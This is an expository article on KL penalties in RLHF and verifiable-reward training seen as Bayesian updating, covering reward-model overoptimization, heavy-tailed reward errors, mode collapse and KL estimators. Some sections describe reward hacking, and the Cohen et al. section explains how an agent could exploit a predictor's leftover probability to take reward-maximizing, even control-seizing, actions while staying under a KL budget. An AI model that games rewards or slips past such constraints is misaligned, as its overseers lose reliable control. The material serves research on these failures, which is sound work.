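Kulveit largely conceded the point and attributed the difference to when the priors are fixed. A person builds a model of the world around a few fixed variables from the start. Those variables influence everything the person learns, so much that plans violating them rarely come to mind. A language model first learns to predict with no fixed priors, and developers then try to patch it. He called the result "way more shallow".

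Something may be a preference even if it is easy to remove. Anyone can turn down a thermostat, but it keeps heating the room until someone does. The objection is stronger against the word "fixed", because a fixed prior is one that observations don't revise. In Kulveit and rosehadshar's translation, training text is sensory input, so someone who undoes fine-tuning with a small set of contrary examples has revised the model's expectation by giving it observations.

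A deployed model's parameters stay the same while people use it, whether or not it has been fine-tuned, so this can't be what fine-tuning adds. A better test is whether the expectation survives contrary evidence in the prompt. Suppose a base model gives a 60% chance that an assistant's next reply will be polite, and each rude sentence in the conversation divides those odds by five. Fine-tuning with β at 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.69 multiplies the odds of politeness by about 1,000 in every context.

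| Rude sentences so far | Base model | Optimal fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 6% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 71% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 9% |

A fixed prior would stay at 99.9% in every row. With a finite reward and a positive β, the target distribution has only a strong prior, which enough contrary text can outweigh. To fix the prior completely, a developer would need a target that gives rude replies zero probability, like the curse filter. A KL penalty therefore works against fixing a belief in the strict sense, because it preserves how the base model responds to context.

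Research on fine-tuned models broadly supports calling fine-tuning "shallow". Safety training seems to mostly affect the first few words of a reply, and further training, even on harmless data, can bring back some of a model's earlier behavior. These findings mostly concern refusals of harmful requests, so they may not apply to everything that fine-tuning changes.

Kulveit's explanation also predicts that a preference will hold better if training includes it from the start. The pretraining experiments with "good" and "bad" tokens offer some indirect support, since the tokens worked better for personal information when training included them throughout. But those experiments did not involve reinforcement learning.

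Human priors may be less fixed than the contrast suggests. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe goals as predictions with high precision. Some predictions about the state of the body are precise from birth, while others gain precision through repeated action, as habits do, or through learning from parents and peers. They add that these predictions have no fixed hierarchy, since a hunger striker's commitment outweighs one of the body's deepest predictions. On this view, a fine-tuned expectation differs from a human need in how hard it is to override, and the training that produces it most resembles how people acquire habits.

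## How far the penalty holds a model to its base distribution, from 2022

Contrary text in a prompt can outweigh fine-tuning, so the base model must keep much of its influence. Developers count on that influence to protect against errors in the reward. In Bayesian terms, a good prior should limit the effect of a few mistaken pieces of evidence.

How closely the penalty holds a model to its base distribution depends on β and on the size of the reward model's mistakes. Take the earlier example of a bland, a decent and an excellent reply, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and add a reply that cites an invented source. The base model writes the excellent reply 4.9% of the time and the one with the invented source 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores the first three replies correctly, but it gives the fourth a 4 when its true value is −2.

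| | KL divergence from base model | Share of replies with the invented source | Average score | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0 | 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.32 | 3% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 2.56 | 36% | 2.33 | 0.15 |
| Target, β = 0.25 | 6.74 | 98% | 3.96 | −1.93 |

At β = 1 the prior keeps the one bad score from doing much harm. At β = 0.25 the model cites the invented source almost every time. The update is exact in every row, so a better optimizer would only produce the last row's result more reliably. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood", which seems the right name, because the formula applies equally when the score is not evidence of quality.

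### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) measured how far real training follows this pattern. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of replies with this "gold" model and used most of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

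They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they found that these curves fit the gold reward well:

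best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a is the rate of improvement early on, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 6.25 and returns to its starting point at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

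Larger proxies had a lower b. Training them on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues suggest, based on Korbak and colleagues' account, that this happens because a larger model is a better prior and the evidence is the same.

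Errors that follow a bell curve and are unrelated to true quality can't explain the fall, because they only dilute the gains. If such errors vary as much as quality does, half of every point gained on the proxy is a real improvement, however far training goes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to replies unlike those the proxy learned from. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces the damage to errors among the highest-scoring replies. These errors do little harm at low divergence but make performance collapse at high divergence. According to the paper, a reward model that ranks the best replies correctly is enough to guide training.

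The gold model is a stand-in for people. Any gap between what labelers choose and what they want would be in addition to the errors in this experiment.

### A penalty or an early stop

Gao and colleagues ran nearly all of these experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the language model's proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise its gold reward. The penalized runs settled at a smaller divergence, like unpenalized runs stopped early.

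This is awkward for the idea that a better approximation to the posterior gives a better model. Of all the distributions at a given divergence from the base model, π* has the highest average proxy reward, so a run that gets closer to π* should earn more proxy reward for its divergence. The penalized runs did earn more, but the extra reward didn't make the model better. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. They don't know why PPO's limit on each update, which also slowed the drift in the unpenalized runs, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

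Other sources consider the penalty more effective. Lambert says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, though training may take more steps to reach that divergence. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) agrees that the penalty significantly reduces the exploitation of reward errors, but objects that it restricts what the model can learn.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared several ways to restrain reinforcement learning on instruction-following data, tuning the strength of each. Unrestrained reinforcement learning usually improved only modestly on the starting model. A KL penalty worked fairly well, and resetting the reference model during training sometimes worked better. Gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients and makes no reference to the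 prior, did best in most cases. Its advantage was largest with weak reward models, where protection matters most. We can't tell from a comparison of finished models whether stopping training at the right time would have worked as well as the KL penalty.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound for a softened form of best-of-n. Under this bound, the strongest possible selection is best when the reward is accurate, and an intermediate strength is best when it isn't. Whichever method developers use, they need to know how far the model can diverge from its base distribution before the reward model becomes unreliable.

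### How much divergence the comparisons can support

Korbak and colleagues left the square-root relation between reward and KL divergence unexplained. The Anthropic paper that reported it, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), offers a reason. For small changes to a model, reward grows in proportion to the change, and KL divergence grows in proportion to the square of the change. The paper also raises the possibility that reward can grow at most linearly with the square root of KL divergence.

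Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit of this kind for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They add a second limit, which depends on the number of comparisons M:

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence, and p is the fraction of possible replies that are candidate answers to a given prompt. The first limit holds because the base model generates replies without using their rewards, so any improvement requires moving away from the base model. The second holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M replies and provide no information about the rest.

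With 300,000 comparisons and p equal to one in a thousand, the logarithm is 6.4, and the gain can't exceed 3.6σ at any divergence. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm to 8.7 and the limit to 4.2σ. A sensible cap on divergence therefore grows by only about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in data. This gives developers some of the guidance on β that Korbak and colleagues said the Bayesian view lacked.

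Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The predicted dependence on the amount of data fit the results closely, with R² between 97% and 99%, and it held for noisy labels and for both best-of-n and exponential reweighting.

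New comparisons help more if they cover text the model currently writes. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times over the same total distance increases the true reward by an amount proportional to log k. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining slows overoptimization, with diminishing returns. It also reports overoptimization in DPO and related methods, sometimes before one full pass through the data, so removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) treats the choice of which texts to label as part of the design and takes the later reweighting into account.

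A reward model's single number gives no indication of how reliable it is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace that number with a distribution over possible rewards. Suppose reply A certainly deserves 1, and reply B is equally likely to deserve 3 or −1, so that both average 1. At β = 1, averaging exp(r) over the possibilities gives B an effective reward of log((e³ + e⁻¹)/2), or 2.3. Averaging the weights this way favors the reply about which we know least, as in the optimistic calculation that made Gamble attractive. The pessimistic version of the formula is

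effective reward = −β × log( average of exp(−r/β) )

which gives B −0.3 and leaves A at 1. Hahami and colleagues show that several existing ways of combining reward models, such as taking the average or the worst case, are limits or approximations of this formula. The caution is an extra choice by the designer, since the ordinary averaging of evidence pushes the other way.

### Errors with heavy tails

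*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from its base distribution, without becoming any more useful. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, which makes extreme values much more likely than under a bell curve. Stock market returns are a familiar example. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

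A model can raise its average reward by behaving exactly like the base model nearly all the time and very occasionally writing a text with an enormous reward. To raise the average by at least 10, we can pick a threshold t and make the model exceed it with probability 10/t. The KL penalty depends on how often the base model already exceeds t.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence if the base probability is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if it is exp(−t) (light tail) |
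| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the cost falls towards zero as the threshold rises. With the light tail it never does.

The theorem covers single replies, where the environment adds no randomness and the reward depends only on the finished text. It requires the base model's rewards to be heavy-tailed with a finite average. If true value is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can hardly change its average, so almost all of the extra reward is error. This holds even if the errors aren't independent of true value. But the theorem shows only that policies with high reward and tiny divergence exist, and Kwa and colleagues say the outcome in practice depends on how training goes.

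Heavy tails also break the Bayesian formula. The normalizing constant Z is the base model's average of exp(r/β), and for a heavy-tailed reward that average is infinite at every β, so there is no target distribution to approximate. A real network can write only finitely many texts of limited length, so its Z is finite, but a few texts with extreme rewards could account for most of it. When exp(r/β) is the probability that a text is good, neither it nor Z can exceed one. Literal conditioning on a yes-or-no fact therefore avoids this problem, as does any reward with an upper limit. But a limit can introduce other errors. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would ignore the largest gains and losses.

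Conditioning on a high score is no safer than maximizing it. Suppose we keep only texts that score above some threshold, and the scorer's errors are independent of true value. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the average true value of the texts we keep falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. If the errors have very light tails, that average grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues illustrate how much independence matters with a scorer that is accurate for unusually good and unusually bad texts but noisy for ordinary ones. Even if its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go mainly to ordinary texts with large positive errors.

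To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked close to a bell curve. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked close to a bell curve, but the larger model's were ambiguous. They also searched for the token sequences that the larger model scored highest. The best one they found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and the chat model gave it a log probability of about −1,340. If the chat model were changed to write this sequence 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the original would be 13.35, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

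This evidence suggests that the catastrophic case is not a problem for ordinary reward models today, though the search couldn't cover every possible text. It also leaves Gao and colleagues' curves unexplained, since light-tailed, independent errors should not make true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason for the fall is that the errors depend on true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of RLHF.

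In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and make the tails heavier artificially to study the problem. They replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average ratio π/π0, whereas KL is the average of the logarithm. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, the order-2 divergence is 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4, so the trick incurs a larger penalty as the threshold rises.

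They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, with artificial tails and with token sequences chosen to fool a reward model, the Rényi limit kept proxy and gold rewards in better agreement than KL did. The best policy under the order-2 limit multiplies each text's probability under π0 by how far its reward exceeds some threshold, and gives texts below the threshold zero probability. This still reweights the prior, but a reward twice as far above the threshold only doubles a text's weight.

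### A prior that can't rule anything out

The penalty might also fail because of the base model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider an agent whose penalty keeps it close to a model that predicts what trustworthy people would do. Developers want the agent to act like those people, but they can only measure its distance from the predictor.

The two distances can be very different. Suppose people never take some harmful action, and a predictor trained on their behavior gives it a probability of one in a thousand. This is an excellent prediction, since the KL divergence from the people to the predictor is only 0.001. An agent that copies the predictor incurs no penalty, but the KL divergence from the agent to the people is infinite because the agent sometimes takes the harmful action.

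A careful Bayesian predictor has to leave such gaps. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal one that considers every computer program that might describe human behavior and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that predicts people well, there is a second program that matches it until some event that has never happened before, then switches to maximizing the agent's reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so if the switch adds 20 bits, the second program keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight, however much data the predictor has seen.

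An agent can exploit that millionth by waiting for the new event and then acting as the second program predicts. The KL divergence is at most 20 × 0.69, or about 14, for the rest of the agent's life. It doesn't keep growing with each action because the predictor treats the actions so far as evidence about whom it is imitating, and soon predicts similar ones. The agent benefits here from the error that Ortega and colleagues described.

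The argument requires an event with a short description and a reward with a short program, and it assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extraordinarily slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

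No real network is an ideal Bayesian predictor, so they also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open base model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward for each exchange was a small sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's reply was. An ordinary per-token penalty proved hard to tune, so they built a network whose total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit, either 10 or 20 per 256-token conversation.

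The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and silent exchanges were so short that many fit into one conversation. The agents used much of their KL budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned silence a high probability, so continuing used little more of the budget. With a budget of 20, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teacher above the agent in 85% of comparisons at a budget of 10 and 89% at 20.

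A divergence of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behavior than from the model of human behavior. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of silent replies, so a small divergence per token is little reassurance. The experiment tests only part of the theory, because the theorem relies on a behavior being simple because it maximizes reward, and silence is simple for other reasons.

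Their alternative is a pessimistic predictor. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the people, and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the people would. A model kept close to the predictor is then guaranteed to be at least as close to the people, and the predictor gives zero probability to any action they would never take.

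These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Suppose that in a new situation, a person would certainly carry on working under one hypothesis, but would certainly seize control of the reward under another that has a millionth of the weight. If both hypotheses are in the set, each action has a lowest probability of zero, so the agent must ask. If the set excludes the second hypothesis, the agent carries on working. Including more hypotheses makes the agent safer but also makes it ask more often, though Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the probability of asking shrinks over time.

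Nobody knows how to compute this predictor efficiently, so they could not test it. Several separately trained networks might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every hypothesis that matters.

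## Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty or none, 2025 and 2026

Many of the reasons for using a KL penalty arise because the reward model is unreliable. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace that model with a program that checks the answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. For code, the checking program runs a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has become the standard way to train models that reason at length before they answer.

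The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program marks them, and training then proceeds much as in RLHF. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution's reward with the average reward for all the sampled solutions to the same problem.

GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but many developers have since weakened or removed it. Dymetman (2026) writes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that those who removed the penalty considered it unnecessarily conservative for long reasoning. Others keep it with a coefficient β of around 0.001, far below the 0.03 and 0.1 that OpenAI used for summaries in 2019.

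The length of the texts helps explain this. Suppose a trained model writes a solution of 10,000 tokens and gives each token a probability 1% higher than the base model would. The log ratio for the whole solution is then about 100. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 10, ten times the reward for a correct answer. With β at 0.001, it is about 0.1.

### Conditioning on a correct answer

With a reward of 0 or 1, the target distribution π* multiplies the base model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). Dymetman calculates that for 90% of the target's answers to be correct, β must be 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Since the same β gives different success rates for different base models, he suggests that developers choose a success rate and work out β from it.

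As β approaches zero, the target approaches the base model conditioned on the answer being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Incorrect solutions disappear, while correct ones keep their probabilities relative to one another. A small β brings the target closer to literal conditioning here because the evidence, whether the answer is correct, is a definite fact about the text. With a learned reward model, the evidence is doubtful, and using a small β amounts to counting it several times.

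Dymetman also proves that the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that is always correct. This divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the base model's success rate, so it is 2.3 for a success rate of 10% and 6.9 for 0.1%. The 10,000-token solution above has a log ratio of about 100, which suggests that the model has drifted much further from the base model than selecting correct answers requires.

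If β is exactly zero, the objective no longer singles out the filtered model, for the same reason that the "Paris" reward did not favor varied sentences.

### Small differences in reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that the target often lacks variety even with the penalty in place. They compare two texts, A and B, by dividing one target probability by the other, which removes the constant Z:

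π*(A) / π*(B) = π0(A) / π0(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the base model's ratio is unchanged for any β. If they differ, dividing by a small β greatly magnifies the difference. For example, suppose a base model gives one correct answer with probability 0.09, another with probability 0.01, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The table shows the target at β = 0.001.

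| Answer | Base model | Equal rewards | Rare answer scores 0.01 more | Common answer scores 0.01 more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common, correct | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.0004 | 0.999995 |
| Rare, correct | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.9996 | 0.000005 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal rewards, the two correct answers stay at 9 to 1. A reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, which leaves practically only the higher-scoring answer. If the rare answer scored 0.01 more, the two would be equally probable only at a β of 0.0046. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this balance in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. They predicted that the preference between two good outputs would switch at a β of 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

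*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that the penalized optimum gives every option a probability above zero, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but even a probability of 0.000005 meets that condition. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward text to have a high probability, which is closer to what users mean by variety.

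They also trained a three-billion-parameter language model to write a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Over a range of β values and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers in all but one run. In most runs, that number was 1, which the base model already favored.

This shows that collapse is common, but the target explains only part of it. Both answers earned the same reward, so the target keeps the base model's ratio between them, which favors 1. A run that settled on 2 therefore cannot have matched the target, and a run that settled on 1 matched it only if the base model almost never wrote 2. Training must have removed variety that the target contained.

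### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers have the same target probability. In each batch, the algorithm takes the solutions that score above a threshold and picks the one that the base model finds most probable as an anchor. Every other good solution x then gets the reward

r(anchor) + β log( π0(anchor) / π0(x) )

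In the example with two correct answers, the rare one gets a bonus of 0.001 × log 9, or about 0.0022, which exactly cancels the base model's preference for the common answer. On the task with the numbers 1 and 2, in many runs with MARA the model wrote both about equally often and still learned the format.

The researchers also tested MARA on open-ended chat, using a separate reward model to score responses to new prompts. MARA scored 1.45, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for the standard algorithm that MARA modified. It did better on two of three measures of variety, but scored no higher than GRPO on the third, which was based on differences in meaning. In a drug-design test with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, a chemical language model found 1,235 high-scoring molecules with MARA and 1,098 without it.

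*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward causes the collapse and that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward it. Its remedy divides the reward for each outcome by the model's current probability of producing it, which also removes the advantage that common outcomes have.

These remedies depart from part of the Bayesian interpretation. MARA removes the base model's influence among good answers, where Korbak and colleagues wanted to keep it. Giving good answers equal probability makes sense for a choice between 1 and 2, or between candidate drugs, but it would be a strange goal for long texts, because a correct proof has far more awkward versions than natural ones. MARA adjusts only solutions that the model has already written, so it may never come close to equal probabilities.

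### A network that can't match its target

Dymetman offers one explanation for why training removes more variety than the target does. A network may be unable to represent the filtered model, and a small β then favors a collapsed alternative that it can represent. For any two models, the difference in the penalized objective is

difference in success rate − β × difference in KL divergence from the base model

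In one of his examples, a problem has three correct answers. One model is right 93% of the time and otherwise closely resembles the filtered model. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Their KL divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22. When β is below about 0.06, the repetitive model scores higher because its five-point advantage in accuracy outweighs its larger KL penalty.

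Dymetman then trained a tiny model to write sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its last token matches its first, as in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chose each token based only on the one before it, so it had no direct access to the first token when choosing the third. It could still produce correct sequences, for example by copying the previous token each time, which gives 000, 111 or 222.

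| β | What the trained model writes |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, with the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20%, 222 in 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6% |

The filtered model gives about half its probability to the six correct sequences that contain more than one distinct token, such as 020, which the trained model rarely writes when β is 0.2 or less. The tiny model could have come closer to the filtered model. The version trained with a very small β would have to move about 67% of its probability to other sequences to match the filtered model exactly, compared with 37% for the best version Dymetman found.

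A large language model can see all the earlier tokens, so the example exaggerates the limitation. Dymetman points to proofs that, for some base models, no ordinary language model can match the filtered version, even when the check is fairly simple. He calls his account of collapse a qualitative prediction. When he let each token depend on all earlier ones, the model could represent the filtered version, but training from the base model still collapsed at small β.

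### Variety lost by chance

Random variation in training can also remove correct answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, first consider an ideal update that raises the reward while staying near the current model. This update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded solutions by the same factor, so with rewards of 0 and 1, the effective target is the current model filtered to correct answers. If every step were ideal, training with no penalty toward the base model would still lead to the filtered base model.

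Real training estimates each update from a limited number of samples. Suppose a model gives two correct answers equal probability, but one happens to appear more often in a batch, and the update moves the model to 60% and 40%. Both answers were equally likely to gain, so the expected probability of each is still 50%, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in either case. The updated model then produces the next batch, and nothing in the training restores equal probabilities. Small populations lose genetic variants similarly, even when no variant has an advantage.

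Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls in a simplified version of this process, in which every sample gets the same reward, though individual updates can raise it. The proof requires entropy to be concave along each update, which may not always hold in a real network. The theory also predicts that expected entropy falls even when every sample gets a reward of −1. Each step then makes the sampled text less probable, which usually spreads the probabilities out, but rare, large drops in entropy should outweigh the usual increases. The researchers observed such drops in their experiments.

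Chance would explain why some runs of the number task settled on 2. Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that applies only to changes in the distribution among correct solutions. Training could then move the model away from the base model's wrong answers without restriction, while keeping the variety of its correct ones.

### The penalty in the code

Even where a recipe includes a KL penalty, the program may not apply the one in the formula. Nobody can sum over every possible solution, so programs estimate the divergence from the tokens that the model writes. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study two common estimates for each token:

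K1 = log( π / π0 )

K3 = π0 / π − 1 − log( π0 / π )

Both estimates are correct on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. Developers can subtract either estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss that training minimizes. That choice affects the gradient, the direction in which training changes the network.

| Estimate and place | Average effect on the network | Result in training |
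| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward | The intended penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | A distorted penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | A penalty with the base model first | Stable |

A two-token example shows why K1 has no effect on average when it is placed in the loss. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1. If we slightly raise the raw score for A, log π(A) rises at a rate of 0.1 and log π(B) falls at a rate of 0.9. The model writes A nine times as often as B, so the two effects cancel on average. The base model's probabilities don't enter this calculation. The term adds noise to training without pulling the network toward anything.

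GRPO popularized K3 in the loss. For each token, its average effect is that of a penalty on D(π0, π), whereas the stated objective uses D(π, π0). GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy for whole texts when the base model comes first:

π(x) = β π0(x) / (Λ − r(x))

Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the base model is right 10% of the time and β is 0.1, this policy is right 91% of the time, compared with 99.96% for π*. Texts with equal reward still keep their relative probabilities, so reversing the order doesn't restore variety. The formula describes GRPO only loosely, because GRPO applies its penalty token by token to texts from the trained model.

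Shah and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and a Llama model with eight billion on mathematics problems. With β at 0.05, both models scored higher with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. The relative gains for Qwen were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, and for Llama they were 16% and 4%. Lower values of β generally gave better results, which supports the move toward weak penalties.

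They also tested a common time-saving setup, in which the model that writes solutions lags several updates behind the model that learns from them. Some runs without a penalty became unstable, but a β of 0.005 steadied them if the KL estimate was in the right place. In these runs the penalty served as a training aid, as Korbak's critics had described it. The results also make it hard to interpret reports that the penalty has little effect, because a program with K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average.

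### New abilities or better odds

If training only reweights the base model's solutions, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 95% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%, but the average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 99.7% to 50%.

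Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25.

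They conclude that the base model's abilities limit what current training of this kind can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve.

ProRL, which presents a recipe for unusually long training, counters that the pattern appears only in areas where the starting model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially extend reasoning elsewhere. The recipe keeps a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. In Bayesian terms, the posterior becomes the next prior. If each stage reached its optimum, two stages at the same β would give the same result as one stage at half that β, so resets gradually weaken the original model's influence.

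*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) compared ProRL's models with the 1.5-billion-parameter model they started from, which had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard graph coloring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph coloring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
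| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

Across all the researchers' tests, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both solved another 2,388. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which gives some support to the argument about less familiar areas. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. Every other trained model the researchers examined also lost more questions than it gained, though for some the difference was very small.

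With rewards of 0 and 1, π* multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor, exp(1/β). A network that matched π* would beat its starting model at any number of attempts, until both solved every problem. So a decline at large k means training has departed from the posterior. Some of the departure may come from poor generalization, since these were test problems, and some from the processes that Dymetman and Huang and colleagues describe.

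The gains are harder to classify as either reweighting or new abilities. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so any change in what it writes is technically a reweighting. But if training raised a model's chance of writing a particular proof from one in a trillion to one in two, most people would call that a new ability. Wu and colleagues therefore count a problem as solved only if a correct solution appears within a set number of attempts.

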